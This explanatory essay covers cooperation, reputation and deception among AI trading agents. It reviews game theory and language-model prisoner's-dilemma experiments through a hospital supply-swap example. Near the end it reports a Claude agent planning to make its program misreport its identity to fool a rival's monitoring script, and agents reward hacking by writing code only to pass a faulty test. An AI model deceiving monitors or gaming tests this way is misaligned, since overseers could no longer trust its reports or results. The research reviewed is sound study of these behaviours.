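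Bob's interpretation of a refusal by Alice depends on whether he had just refused her. With a 2.5% chance of error in each move, an unprovoked refusal lowers his estimate of the probability that she is a reciprocator from 50% to below 5%. If he had just refused her, her refusal would instead raise that estimate to about 66%, because a reciprocator would also have refused and an altruist would almost certainly have given. Image scoring would treat both refusals the same way.

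Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the design in simulated populations where agents copied the types that earned more points. In one set of simulations, the costs, benefits and options changed at every interaction. At an error rate of 2.5%, selfish agents did best when pairs met only once or twice, and Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. In games of nine interactions, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents as long as the error rate was below 30%.

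The Bayesian Reciprocator also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, several more forgiving strategies and an extortion strategy. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperative strategies broke down completely once errors exceeded 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator still outcompeted the others at error rates of 20–30%. A single defection by an established partner barely changes its belief about that partner, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates every time. Constant defection still won when games were very short or errors were very frequent.

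In simulations where each pair met only once, selfish agents dominated when outsiders could see few interactions, and Bayesian Reciprocators took over as more became visible. Greater visibility also helped observers tell reciprocators from altruists faster, because altruists kept helping agents that everyone knew to be selfish. Unlike the agents of Weis and colleagues, the reciprocators did not have to discover cooperation through training. Their preferences already favoured it, so better information mainly helped them cooperate with the right partners. Misperceived actions did more harm than accidental moves, and selfish agents won once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

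The design avoids both difficulties that learning agents face elsewhere. The agent's starting beliefs include every type in the tournament, so the grain-of-truth condition holds by construction. The agent also chooses each move by the utility of the present interaction alone, regardless of how many remain. A known last round therefore gives it no reason to defect, which is the step backward induction would start from.

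The Bayesian Reciprocator doesn't count rounds, so a partner that does could exploit it. The selfish type in the tournaments considered only the current interaction, and the rival strategies in the prisoner's dilemma reacted only to recent moves, so none of them could cooperate until the last round and then defect. A player that did this would look like a reciprocator in every earlier round, and would score higher than a real reciprocator against a Bayesian Reciprocator that trusted it.

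## How do language models use what they know about the horizon and the partner?

A player that counted rounds could exploit the Bayesian Reciprocator by defecting only in the last one. Language models can count rounds, and one sentence in a prompt can give them the number of rounds or the probability that the game will continue. They can also read a partner's past moves and describe what kind of player made them. Models differ sharply in whether they act on this knowledge.

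### The chance of another round

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports on seven tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the hospitals' swaps. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. Every player faced every other, and over five phases the better-scoring strategies gained copies while the rest lost them. Before every move, a model received the payoffs, the recent moves and the chance that the game would stop after each round. It also had to explain its choice, which produced nearly 32,000 explanations. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

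| Stopping chance | δ | Google model | Cooperation | OpenAI model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80% |
| 10% | 0.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | GPT-4o mini | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | GPT-4o mini | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | GPT-4o mini | 96% |

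Grim trigger can support cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. In theory, steady cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed in the first four rows, and impossible in the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior fits this prediction well. GPT-4o mini did the reverse, cooperating more in the very short games than in the longer ones. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen. Even between the two longer settings, GPT-4o mini was more generous when the game was likely to end sooner. After exploiting a partner, it went back to cooperating 33% of the time when the stopping chance was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 25%.

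The explanations partly suggest why. The researchers had two other language models classify a tenth of them. In the shortest games, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified explanations mention the horizon, and only one of those 146 led to cooperation. That one contains the arithmetic mistake described earlier, which put the expected length at four rounds instead of 1.33. The researchers take this as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move. But this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced a number that justified it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini correctly cites the 75% chance of stopping but gives it almost no weight, arguing that cooperating could build trust in case the game goes on.

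The tournaments are better evidence of a difference between two models than of exact rates. Each main condition ran only once, and all the models are now old. The study's counts of how often the models mention the horizon are also inconsistent. One count gives 95% of explanations for Gemini and 76% for the OpenAI models, but the figures for the separate conditions imply about 70% and 58%.

A tournament also shows a model's response only to the situations that arise. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead obtained whole strategies by asking each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each model every question 50 times, in prompts that called the moves L and R and never named the game. They then raised the stopping chance from 1% to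 50% and checked whether each strategy was in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

| Model | Change as the stopping chance rises | In equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | Yes |
| GPT-4o | No steady trend | Yes, except at 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperates less in the first round and after mutual cooperation | No |
| GPT-5 | Cooperates less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection | No |

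The two models that responded sensibly to the horizon were not in equilibrium. Llama ignored the horizon and played grim trigger throughout, but it was always in equilibrium because grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy whenever δ is at least 0.5, and the shortest games had a δ of exactly 0.5. A model can therefore pass an equilibrium test without using the horizon.

Claude's strategy fails the test for a different reason. It cooperates except immediately after its partner has exploited it, a rule known as Forgiver. A partner that always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. In an endless game this averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating. If the game may stop after any round, always defecting earns more on average, because each 5 comes before the 1 that offsets it. With a 50% chance of stopping after each round, the expected total is 7.33 points for constant defection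 and 6 for cooperation.

None of the other four models' strategies tested for that weakness. When Pal and colleagues played the five strategies against one another under fifteen sets of conditions, Claude's came first in twelve. The models nearly always cooperated at first and kept cooperating, so a strategy that repairs occasional breakdowns did well. A purchasing agent that plays this way would also do well, except against a partner that had studied its strategy.

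Changing partners every round also removes the future from each relationship, however long the game lasts. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. No model's cooperation rate fell by more than about five percentage points when partners changed, and that of Microsoft's Phi model rose from 28% to 50%. The comparison is loose because each model played a single run per condition and the partner had no memory in the changing-partner games, so the conditions differed in more than the horizon.

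### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. When told in the prompt that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every game it played, while the other models still cooperated throughout.

Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does, and working this out requires no backward induction. Four of the five models still cooperated in that round, which lost them 2 points against a cooperating partner. GPT-5 defected only in the tenth and last round, but it had little reason to start earlier. It scored 32 against each of the other four models, and defecting in the ninth round as well would have lowered this to 30 if the partner retaliated. It could have gained by starting one round earlier only against its own copy,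 where both defected in the tenth round and scored 28. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that is unable to reason further back from one that correctly expects its partner not to.

People start defecting earlier as they gain experience, as Selten and Stoecker's students did. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in language models. They put five copies of one model in a group and had every pair repeatedly play a ten-round game, with the length stated in the prompt. Each copy saw an anonymous record of the earlier games. They tested two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and three small reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

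The models' first defection did not move steadily earlier. They often defected early or switched back and forth, so their first defection did not mark the end of cooperation. They behaved like the beginners in Embrey and colleagues' experiments, who had not yet learned to cooperate up to a chosen round. Players have to learn that pattern before it can unravel, so this result is not evidence that language models resist unravelling.

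Jung and colleagues then told two of the five copies to cooperate by default, forgive occasional defections and not exploit the final rounds. With reasoning models, the other three copies cooperated about nine percentage points more often than copies in a group without such members, and first defected about 0.6 rounds later. With chat models, however, the other copies cooperated about ten percentage points less often.

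Some of the reasoning models' defections came from a mistake about the horizon. In 30-round games, Qwen3-8B wrote p for the chance that its partner would cooperate, valued cooperation at 3p and defection at 4p + 1, and concluded that defection was always better. That algebra is right for a single round, but a 30-round calculation must also include how each move changes p in later rounds. Kang's agents that looked only one move ahead also left this out, and they defected too.

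As a remedy, Jung and colleagues tried a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the best total. They measured the gap between how often a model cooperated with generous partners and with extortionate ones. In Qwen3-8B, the gap grew from 53 points to 80, mostly because cooperation with generous partners no longer faded. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the three reasoning models tested with the reminder, but the paper's summary table compares its result with the three models' average without it, 29 points, which makes the improvement look about twice as large as it was.

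A bigger gap also doesn't always mean better play. Against the study's strongest extorter, constant cooperation earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run and constant defection earns 1, so an agent that cares only about its own points should cooperate and accept a smaller share than the extorter's. People often refuse such deals even when refusing leaves them worse off, and Jung and colleagues wanted to know whether models behave the same way.

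*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large shifted towards defection late in ten-round games. But GPT-4o was among the models that cooperated through the tenth round in Pal and colleagues' study, so the model alone does not determine the result.

### Recognising the partner

In the first set of tournaments, the models often named the strategy they thought they faced in their explanations. Gemini worked out that one partner was alternating between cooperation and defection, and decided to keep defecting against it. But the most successful player in the longer games with the newer models was a short program. It starts with four possible types (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection), updates their probabilities after every move and plays the best reply to the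 most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two.

The last tournament matched three language models, including Claude 3 Haiku, with that program and a random player. All three language models cooperated more than 90% of the time. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* suggests that Gemini recognised that it faced capable opponents and played more kindly. However, the prompts did not identify the opponents, and after mutual cooperation Gemini cooperated again 99% of the time, as it had among the fixed programs. The same habits would produce more cooperation when fewer partners defect without provocation.

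*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tests whether a model's view of its partner affects its move. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round each time and showed the last ten rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it with two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of partner it faced and one about what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

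In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model first leaned towards cooperating. It then read through the history several times and became confident that the partner would cooperate regardless. Within about five sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply, and it stayed high. The same happened in the other games with this partner. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten, as it became certain of the partner's type. With all five partners, changes in the model's view of the partner predicted later changes in its choice better than the reverse.

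In this case, recognising a partner destroys cooperation, and the model was playing well. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 10 points. Defecting from now on is worth 16.7 against a pushover and 7.3 against grim trigger. If those are the only two possibilities, defection has the higher expected score once the chance of a pushover passes 2 in 7, or about 29%. A model that kept cooperating past that point until it was sure would score lower on average.

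The model did much worse against tit-for-tat, as the table shows. The best-move columns give the average probability of the move that would serve the model best.

| Partner | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
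| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choice against every partner except tit-for-tat. In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification was wrong, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the same piece of reasoning. It tended to return to an old defection in the record and conclude that the partner was hostile, and it rarely reconsidered after that.

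The model caused part of this itself. Once two players have defected against each other for ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player looks exactly like one that always defects, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see how the partner responds. With a 70% chance of another round, defecting once to test a tit-for-tat partner would have reduced the model's payoff by almost nothing if it had then returned to cooperation, but it often didn't.

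These results also qualify the evidence from written explanations, which are an incomplete record of the model's decision. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into likely words, terms for punishment and exploitation often appeared. In roughly 70% of the rounds where these terms appeared, the written reasoning never used them. The written reasoning does still affect the decision, since removing individual sentences changed what came later.

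Models also respond to second-hand information about a partner. Jung and colleagues had models play single rounds against strangers, each with a public score summarising that stranger's recent behaviour. The reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and the chat models 37 percentage points more often. A player that wanted only points would ignore the score in a single anonymous round, because defecting earns more points against anyone. The models seem to apply a general rule that good behaviour deserves cooperation, even when cooperating earns them nothing.

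In all of these cases, a model had to judge its partner by moves or a score. Pal and colleagues' prompts, for instance, describe the partner only as "another agent". These cases don't show how a model would play if it knew which model it was facing, or knew that it was facing a copy of itself.

### When more history means less cooperation

If a model can learn whom it faces from past moves, seeing more of them should help. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds. Copies of the same model played each other and were told that another round was very likely, typically with a 99% chance. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see. These are the cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

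| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral 7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3–54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | 100% |
| 20 | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

One round of memory, which is all tit-for-tat needs, was enough to bring every model to near-full cooperation. With more memory, cooperation stayed the same in five models and collapsed in one. The decline was more common in the other games. In a trust game, Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time with two rounds of history and 10% with eighty.

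Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing what they call the memory curse, but the effect is less uniform than that count suggests. The 18 include Mistral in the trust game, where cooperation was low throughout and fell only from 38% to 35%.

A model that sees only the last two rounds can't hold an older defection against its partner, while one that sees the last eighty reads about the same defection eighty times. Liu and colleagues tested whether longer records reduced cooperation because of their content or merely their length. In the trust game, they kept eighty rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This rules out length alone as the cause, but it doesn't show that the models had been overreacting, because a player shown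 78 rounds of mutual cooperation has good reason to expect more.

Mixed pairs give clearer evidence. When a copy that saw two rounds played one that saw eighty, the copy with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama 4 Scout. Both copies shared the same history of play, so the difference came from how much of it each could see.

Written reasoning often made the problem worse. With eighty rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it gave only its move, but in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues observed that models tend to list past defections in their reasoning, which may make retaliation easier to justify. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied made much the same mistake against tit-for-tat.

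The researchers also trained Mistral on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds, all from a game about contributing to a common pool. With eighty rounds of history, cooperation rose in all four games, including from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the move the reasoning led to, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. Nobody has tested the retrained model against a partner it should defect against.

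A long record need not erode cooperation. The Bayesian Reciprocator barely reacted to a single lapse by an established partner.

### How much depends on the set-up

An experiment can show how models use the horizon only if they know it, and the models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* did not. In the corrected data, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and last round, which is unremarkable for players who don't know that it is the last. The models might have cooperated just as much if they had known, as most of those tested by Pal and colleagues did, but their cooperation would have been evidence about their reasoning only in that case.

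The same audit found another fault. The software cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Some models used all of these on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software filled in a fixed move without warning. This fault is harder to spot from published results because a fixed move repeated every round looks just like a firm strategy. It invalidated the entire profile of one model, Kimi K2, and affected all of the games in the study.

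Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than the horizon does. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt already told models that their reward was their total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" turned Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o from cooperators into near-constant defectors. GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate conditionally. The prompts in the tournaments with GPT-4o mini also told the models to maximise their total score, yet GPT-4o mini still cooperated most of the time. Huynh and colleagues report that playing in Vietnamese instead of English sometimes mattered as much as switching to another model. They also found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed cooperation, although it does not change the required δ.

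Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can alter how much models cooperate. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table to tell models that they were strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoff. The team ran each version 30 times in ten-round games. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated with each other 76 percentage points less often when given the list than when given the paragraph.

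The layout also determined whether GPT-5.2 exploited a partner that always cooperated. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied defected against the same kind of partner after working out what it was, but with GPT-5.2 an experimenter could have obtained either result by reformatting the prompt.

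The effect varied as much between models as between layouts. The gap in cooperation between the list and the paragraph was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek v3.2. How the prompt displayed the history of the game mattered far less, usually changing cooperation by under ten points. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these experiments, though no longer current, and its results show that this sensitivity is not limited to small models. To predict how its purchasing agent would behave, a hospital would have to test the agent with the exact prompt it planned to use.

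## Can an agent fake its type or hide its horizon?

An agent can pass for a reciprocator by acting like one, or by displaying whatever mark others use to recognise one. Acting like a reciprocator, as the selfish agent does in the model of Kreps and colleagues, benefits the partner until near the end of the game. An agent that only copies a mark, such as a name, a declared policy or a familiar phrase in the code, can defect immediately, and the copying takes almost no effort.

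### The secret handshake

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) described how a signal could bring cooperation to a population of defectors. Suppose many hospitals make single swaps with random partners, and every agent defects and earns 1 point. A few new agents then appear. They send a signal, which loses them no points, cooperate with anyone who sends it back, and defect against everyone else. If they make up 10% of the population, they average 1.2 points a swap while the others still average 1. If agents with higher scores become more common, the newcomers spread.

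But any agent can learn the signal. An agent that sends it and then defects against everyone averages 1.4 points in the same population, so it spreads faster than the agents it copies. Robson concluded that mutual cooperation can arise in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but cannot last.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found that once imposters have made the old signal worthless, a new group can start again with a different one, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. They calculated that as mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The 2001 journal version claims only "a positive fraction of the time". In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It was generally more common when a lone defector gained little, although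 in some cases raising the defector's payoff increased cooperation.

Robson was more optimistic about the repeated game, where cooperation seemed "ultimately inevitable". Agents that recognise each other's signal can play grim trigger, so an imposter has to copy their moves as well as their signal, at least until it knows the end is near.

### Marks that are hard to copy

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considered signs that people cannot easily fake. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar. But someone known to blush when lying has a great advantage where trust matters, because others can believe them when they don't blush.

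Reading such marks takes effort, so some cheats can go unchecked. According to *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of Frank's argument, the more effort it takes to detect character, the larger the share of defectors in a society. A simple version with the hospitals' payoffs shows why. Suppose an agent can give up k points to find an honest partner for certain, which leaves it with 3 − k. If it trusts a random partner instead, it earns 3 points from an honest one and 0 from a defector, or 3h on average, where h is the share of honest agents. Checking is worthwhile only if h is below 1 − k/3.

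When the share of honest agents is below the threshold, everyone checks, the defectors can trade only with each other, and their share shrinks. When it is above the threshold, checking isn't worth the points, so nobody checks and the defectors multiply. The population therefore settles near the threshold, with about 10% defectors if a check uses up 0.3 points and about 30% if it uses up 0.9. An unreliable check does further harm because it can lead an agent to turn away genuine reciprocators, as the noisy signal did in the earlier example.

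### Which preferences survive

Frank's cooperators have preferences that differ from simple self-interest. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) asked which preferences would survive if agents acted on their own preferences but spread according to the points they earned. In their model, each agent sees its partner's preferences with probability p.

If p is 1, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest payoffs for the pair, can be stable. For the hospitals, that is mutual cooperation. Agents that like cooperating with their own kind can recognize each other, and no other agent can pass as one of them. If p is 0, an agent that likes cooperating is treated no better for it, and only mutual defection is stable.

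In that model, p is given. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each agent has a level of cognitive skill and loses more points for a higher level. When agents of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about the deceiver's next move. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

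The result depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. Each level of skill has a cost and a chance of deceiving the least skilled agents, and the effective cost is the smallest ratio of cost to chance across all levels. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator does not exceed the effective cost. For the hospitals, that gain is 2 points.

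Suppose the only useful skill costs 0.5 points a swap. If it works 20% of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 points and cooperation is stable. If it works 40% of the time, the effective cost is 1.25 points, and a deceiver among cooperators averages 3 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.3 points. Cooperators earn 3, so deceivers spread.

When cooperation is stable, every agent has the lowest level of skill, because no agent gains by acquiring more. When deception is too easy, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of different skill levels coexist and play inefficiently.

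Cooperation is even more fragile if agents sometimes fail to see each other's preferences when nobody is deceiving them. Heller and Mohlin show that if agents see these preferences with probability p, no state of the prisoner's dilemma is stable for any p between 0 and 1, however much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff. Among agents that cooperate with strangers but punish the defectors they recognise, a constant defector averages 5(1 − p) + p points, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation once p exceeds one half. An agent that cheats one time in twenty is harder to deter. It earns slightly more than the others if they tolerate it, but if they refuse to cooperate with anyone who might ever cheat, they cannot cooperate with strangers either.

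These results cover single encounters, and an unstable state can still last a long time, as Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations show. But they make it worth asking how much effort deception takes an AI agent and how often it works. A language model may need no more than an extra line in its instructions to attempt it. The difficulty of deception then depends mostly on how easily other agents are fooled.

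### Can language models spot a liar?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of this. In each run, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, that depended on conditions it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering some of those conditions. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Because the reports overlapped, its lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

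The researchers compared the models with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that dropped the liar.

This scout lied at the same rate throughout the test. An agent that told the truth for months and lied only when a large shipment was at stake would be harder to catch. The test also gave the listener several sources to compare, but a hospital with one trading partner may have no way to check that partner's claims until it opens the boxes.

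Making agents more suspicious could cause a different failure. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the deciding facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that discounts any source the others don't support would do badly at this task, and would also reject honest partners that nobody else can vouch for.

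Some of Anthropic's models also tried to disguise their own work. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first they didn't know about each other. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version report "typescript" when asked for its status, so that a rival agent's monitoring script, which accepted whatever a program reported about itself, would mistake it for the rival's program.

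### Hiding the last round

An agent with one swap left can behave exactly like an agent with fifty left until it defects. Suppose a hospital's agent learns that this swap is its last. If it keeps quiet and defects, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 3. If it announces that it is leaving, a selfish partner defects too and both get 1.

A partner that expects to be cheated in this way has less reason to cooperate in the first place. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of leaving after each swap and learns about its departure just before its last one. Its partner will stay as long as the trade lasts. By cooperating throughout, the partner can expect 27 points instead of 30, because it gets nothing in the last swap. With grim trigger, the partner does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if

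3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + 4δ + δ/(1 − δ).

This requires a δ of about 0.64, compared with 0.5 if neither side knew when the agent would leave. If the agent becomes more likely to leave as a contract nears renewal, its partner may start defecting before the likely date, and an agent that foresees this will defect earlier still. But in Salmi's model, independent private leaving dates did not raise the required δ, because both agents know their own dates and each one's certainty that it is staying makes up for its doubts about the other.

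An announcement is credible if an agent would not want to make it falsely. In the hospitals' game, an agent that falsely announces its departure only provokes its partner to defect, so the partner can believe such an announcement. A promise to stay isn't credible by itself, because an agent about to leave also wants its partner to believe it will stay. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the general case, in which a sender of type t that claims to be type t′ has its payoff reduced by kC(t′, t), where k measures how costly lying is. The message is cheap talk if k is zero and a costly signal if k is positive. A hospital could make its promise to stay more believable by agreeing to a penalty for leaving early that increases the earlier it leaves.

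Requiring notice would also prevent secret departures, but too much notice makes things worse for selfish agents. With one week's notice, both defect in the last swap, and the partner gets 1 point instead of 0. With two weeks' notice, both defect twice, and the partner gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would have got over the same two swaps if the agent had hidden its departure. One week's notice is therefore best for the partner. Longer notice would do less harm among people, since they usually keep cooperating until shortly before a known end.

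A hospital can instead keep the replacement date from its own agent. In Heller's model, an agent that learns of the end with only one round left still cooperates in the second-to-last round, and loses a point if its partner defects there. But if the partner learns of the end with three rounds left and can see that the agent will learn of it this late, the partner does best to cooperate once more before defecting, because it knows the agent will still be cooperating in the next round. The agent's ignorance works as a commitment only if the partner can observe it, so the hospital would have to show that the date does not appear anywhere its agent can read.

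### What could make a claim checkable?

Signed identifiers are the simplest form of evidence. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card describing its skills and how to reach it, and the card can carry a cryptographic signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved the card, but not that the description is accurate or that the agent will deal honestly.

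An identifier also does little to discourage cheating if an agent can easily get another. An agent that takes a new name every week can defect against one trusting partner after another and earn 5 points each time. Partners can stop this by putting newcomers on probation, defecting against them in the first swap and cooperating afterwards if the newcomer cooperated. The cheat then alternates between 0 and 5 points, an average of 2.5 a week, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping its name and cooperating. But every honest newcomer also earns 0 points instead of 3 in its first swap.

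Hardware attestation can address the objection that an agent may not be running the code it shows. As the software loads, a secure chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the result. The partner can compare this with the fingerprint of a known program or model version. If the chip's secret key is safe, a match proves that the machine loaded that software. The key's safety matters when the hospital with a reason to cheat also owns the machine, because it could try to extract the key.

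Attestation could make a short program like CliqueBot usable between two hospitals. It proves much less about a language model, because Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt can turn a cooperator into a defector. The fingerprint would have to cover the prompt as well as the model, and a hospital may not want to show its partner a prompt that contains its target prices. An auditor could inspect the prompt privately and vouch for its fingerprint, but then the partner would have to trust the auditor. Even a complete fingerprint doesn't reveal when the hospital plans to replace the agent.

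If a hospital publishes a policy of never sending expired stock and of giving a week's notice before replacing its agent, its partner can prove that the hospital made these promises and can more easily show when it has broken them. If the promises are part of a contract, a court may enforce them. But the policy does not prove that the agent's instructions match it.

Third-party records show what an agent has done, as long as the people who keep them are accurate and honest. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, provides shared registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and the results of independent checks. Such records can be useful even if they reveal some selfishness, as in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. But the players in that experiment did not know that anyone would see their records. An agent that knows its record will be seen can build a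 good reputation by dealing honestly in boxes of gloves and then cheat on a shipment of expensive drugs.

The record may also describe an agent that no longer exists. Anthropic points out that an owner can copy or repurpose an agent, so a hospital could put a new model or prompt behind a trusted name. Combining records with attestation would let a partner see whether the software had changed since the agent earned its reputation. A changed version would then have to earn trust again, even if the change was only a security update.

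Audits can supply evidence that ordinary trading doesn't. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a relationship in which a sender's deception stays hidden unless someone inspects, and everyone can see when an inspection happens. Detected deception either ends the relationship or leads to a temporary punishment. Lukyanov finds an equilibrium in which inspection follows a cutoff rule, and shows that temporary punishment can support the same cutoffs as ending the relationship. A hospital caught sending bad stock might therefore be suspended rather than permanently excluded, which would also make a mistaken finding less damaging.

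Deposits can make an agent's type matter less, though they don't reveal it. Suppose each hospital leaves a deposit with a third party before every swap and loses it if an independent judge finds that it sent bad stock. With a perfect judge, a deposit of 2 points cancels the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Suppose instead that the judge detects 80% of bad shipments and wrongly condemns 5% of good ones. Defecting then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 75 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least 2/0.75, or about 2.67 points. With that deposit, an honest hospital loses an average of 0.13 points a swap to the judge's mistakes. If forfeited deposits go to the other hospital, that hospital has a reason to complain about good stock.

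A deposit works in the last swap as well as in any other, so the partner doesn't need to know when the agent is leaving. The third party only has to keep the money until someone has opened the boxes.

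## Which assumptions of the models fail for deployed agents?

A deposit protects a hospital whatever kind of agent its partner uses. Most other routes to cooperation work only if the agents resemble the players in the models. Those models generally assume that each player:

- has a fixed type;
- stays in the game and remembers earlier rounds;
- chooses independently of the other player;
- knows what game it is playing and what each outcome is worth;
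- tries to get the highest payoff for itself.

AI agents have violated all of these assumptions in recent experiments or incidents. As a result, some of the models' predictions fail, while others need only a small correction.

### An agent's type can change

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated by writing such code 7% of the time when working alone. Other agents, with the same model and the same rule, could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents who saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

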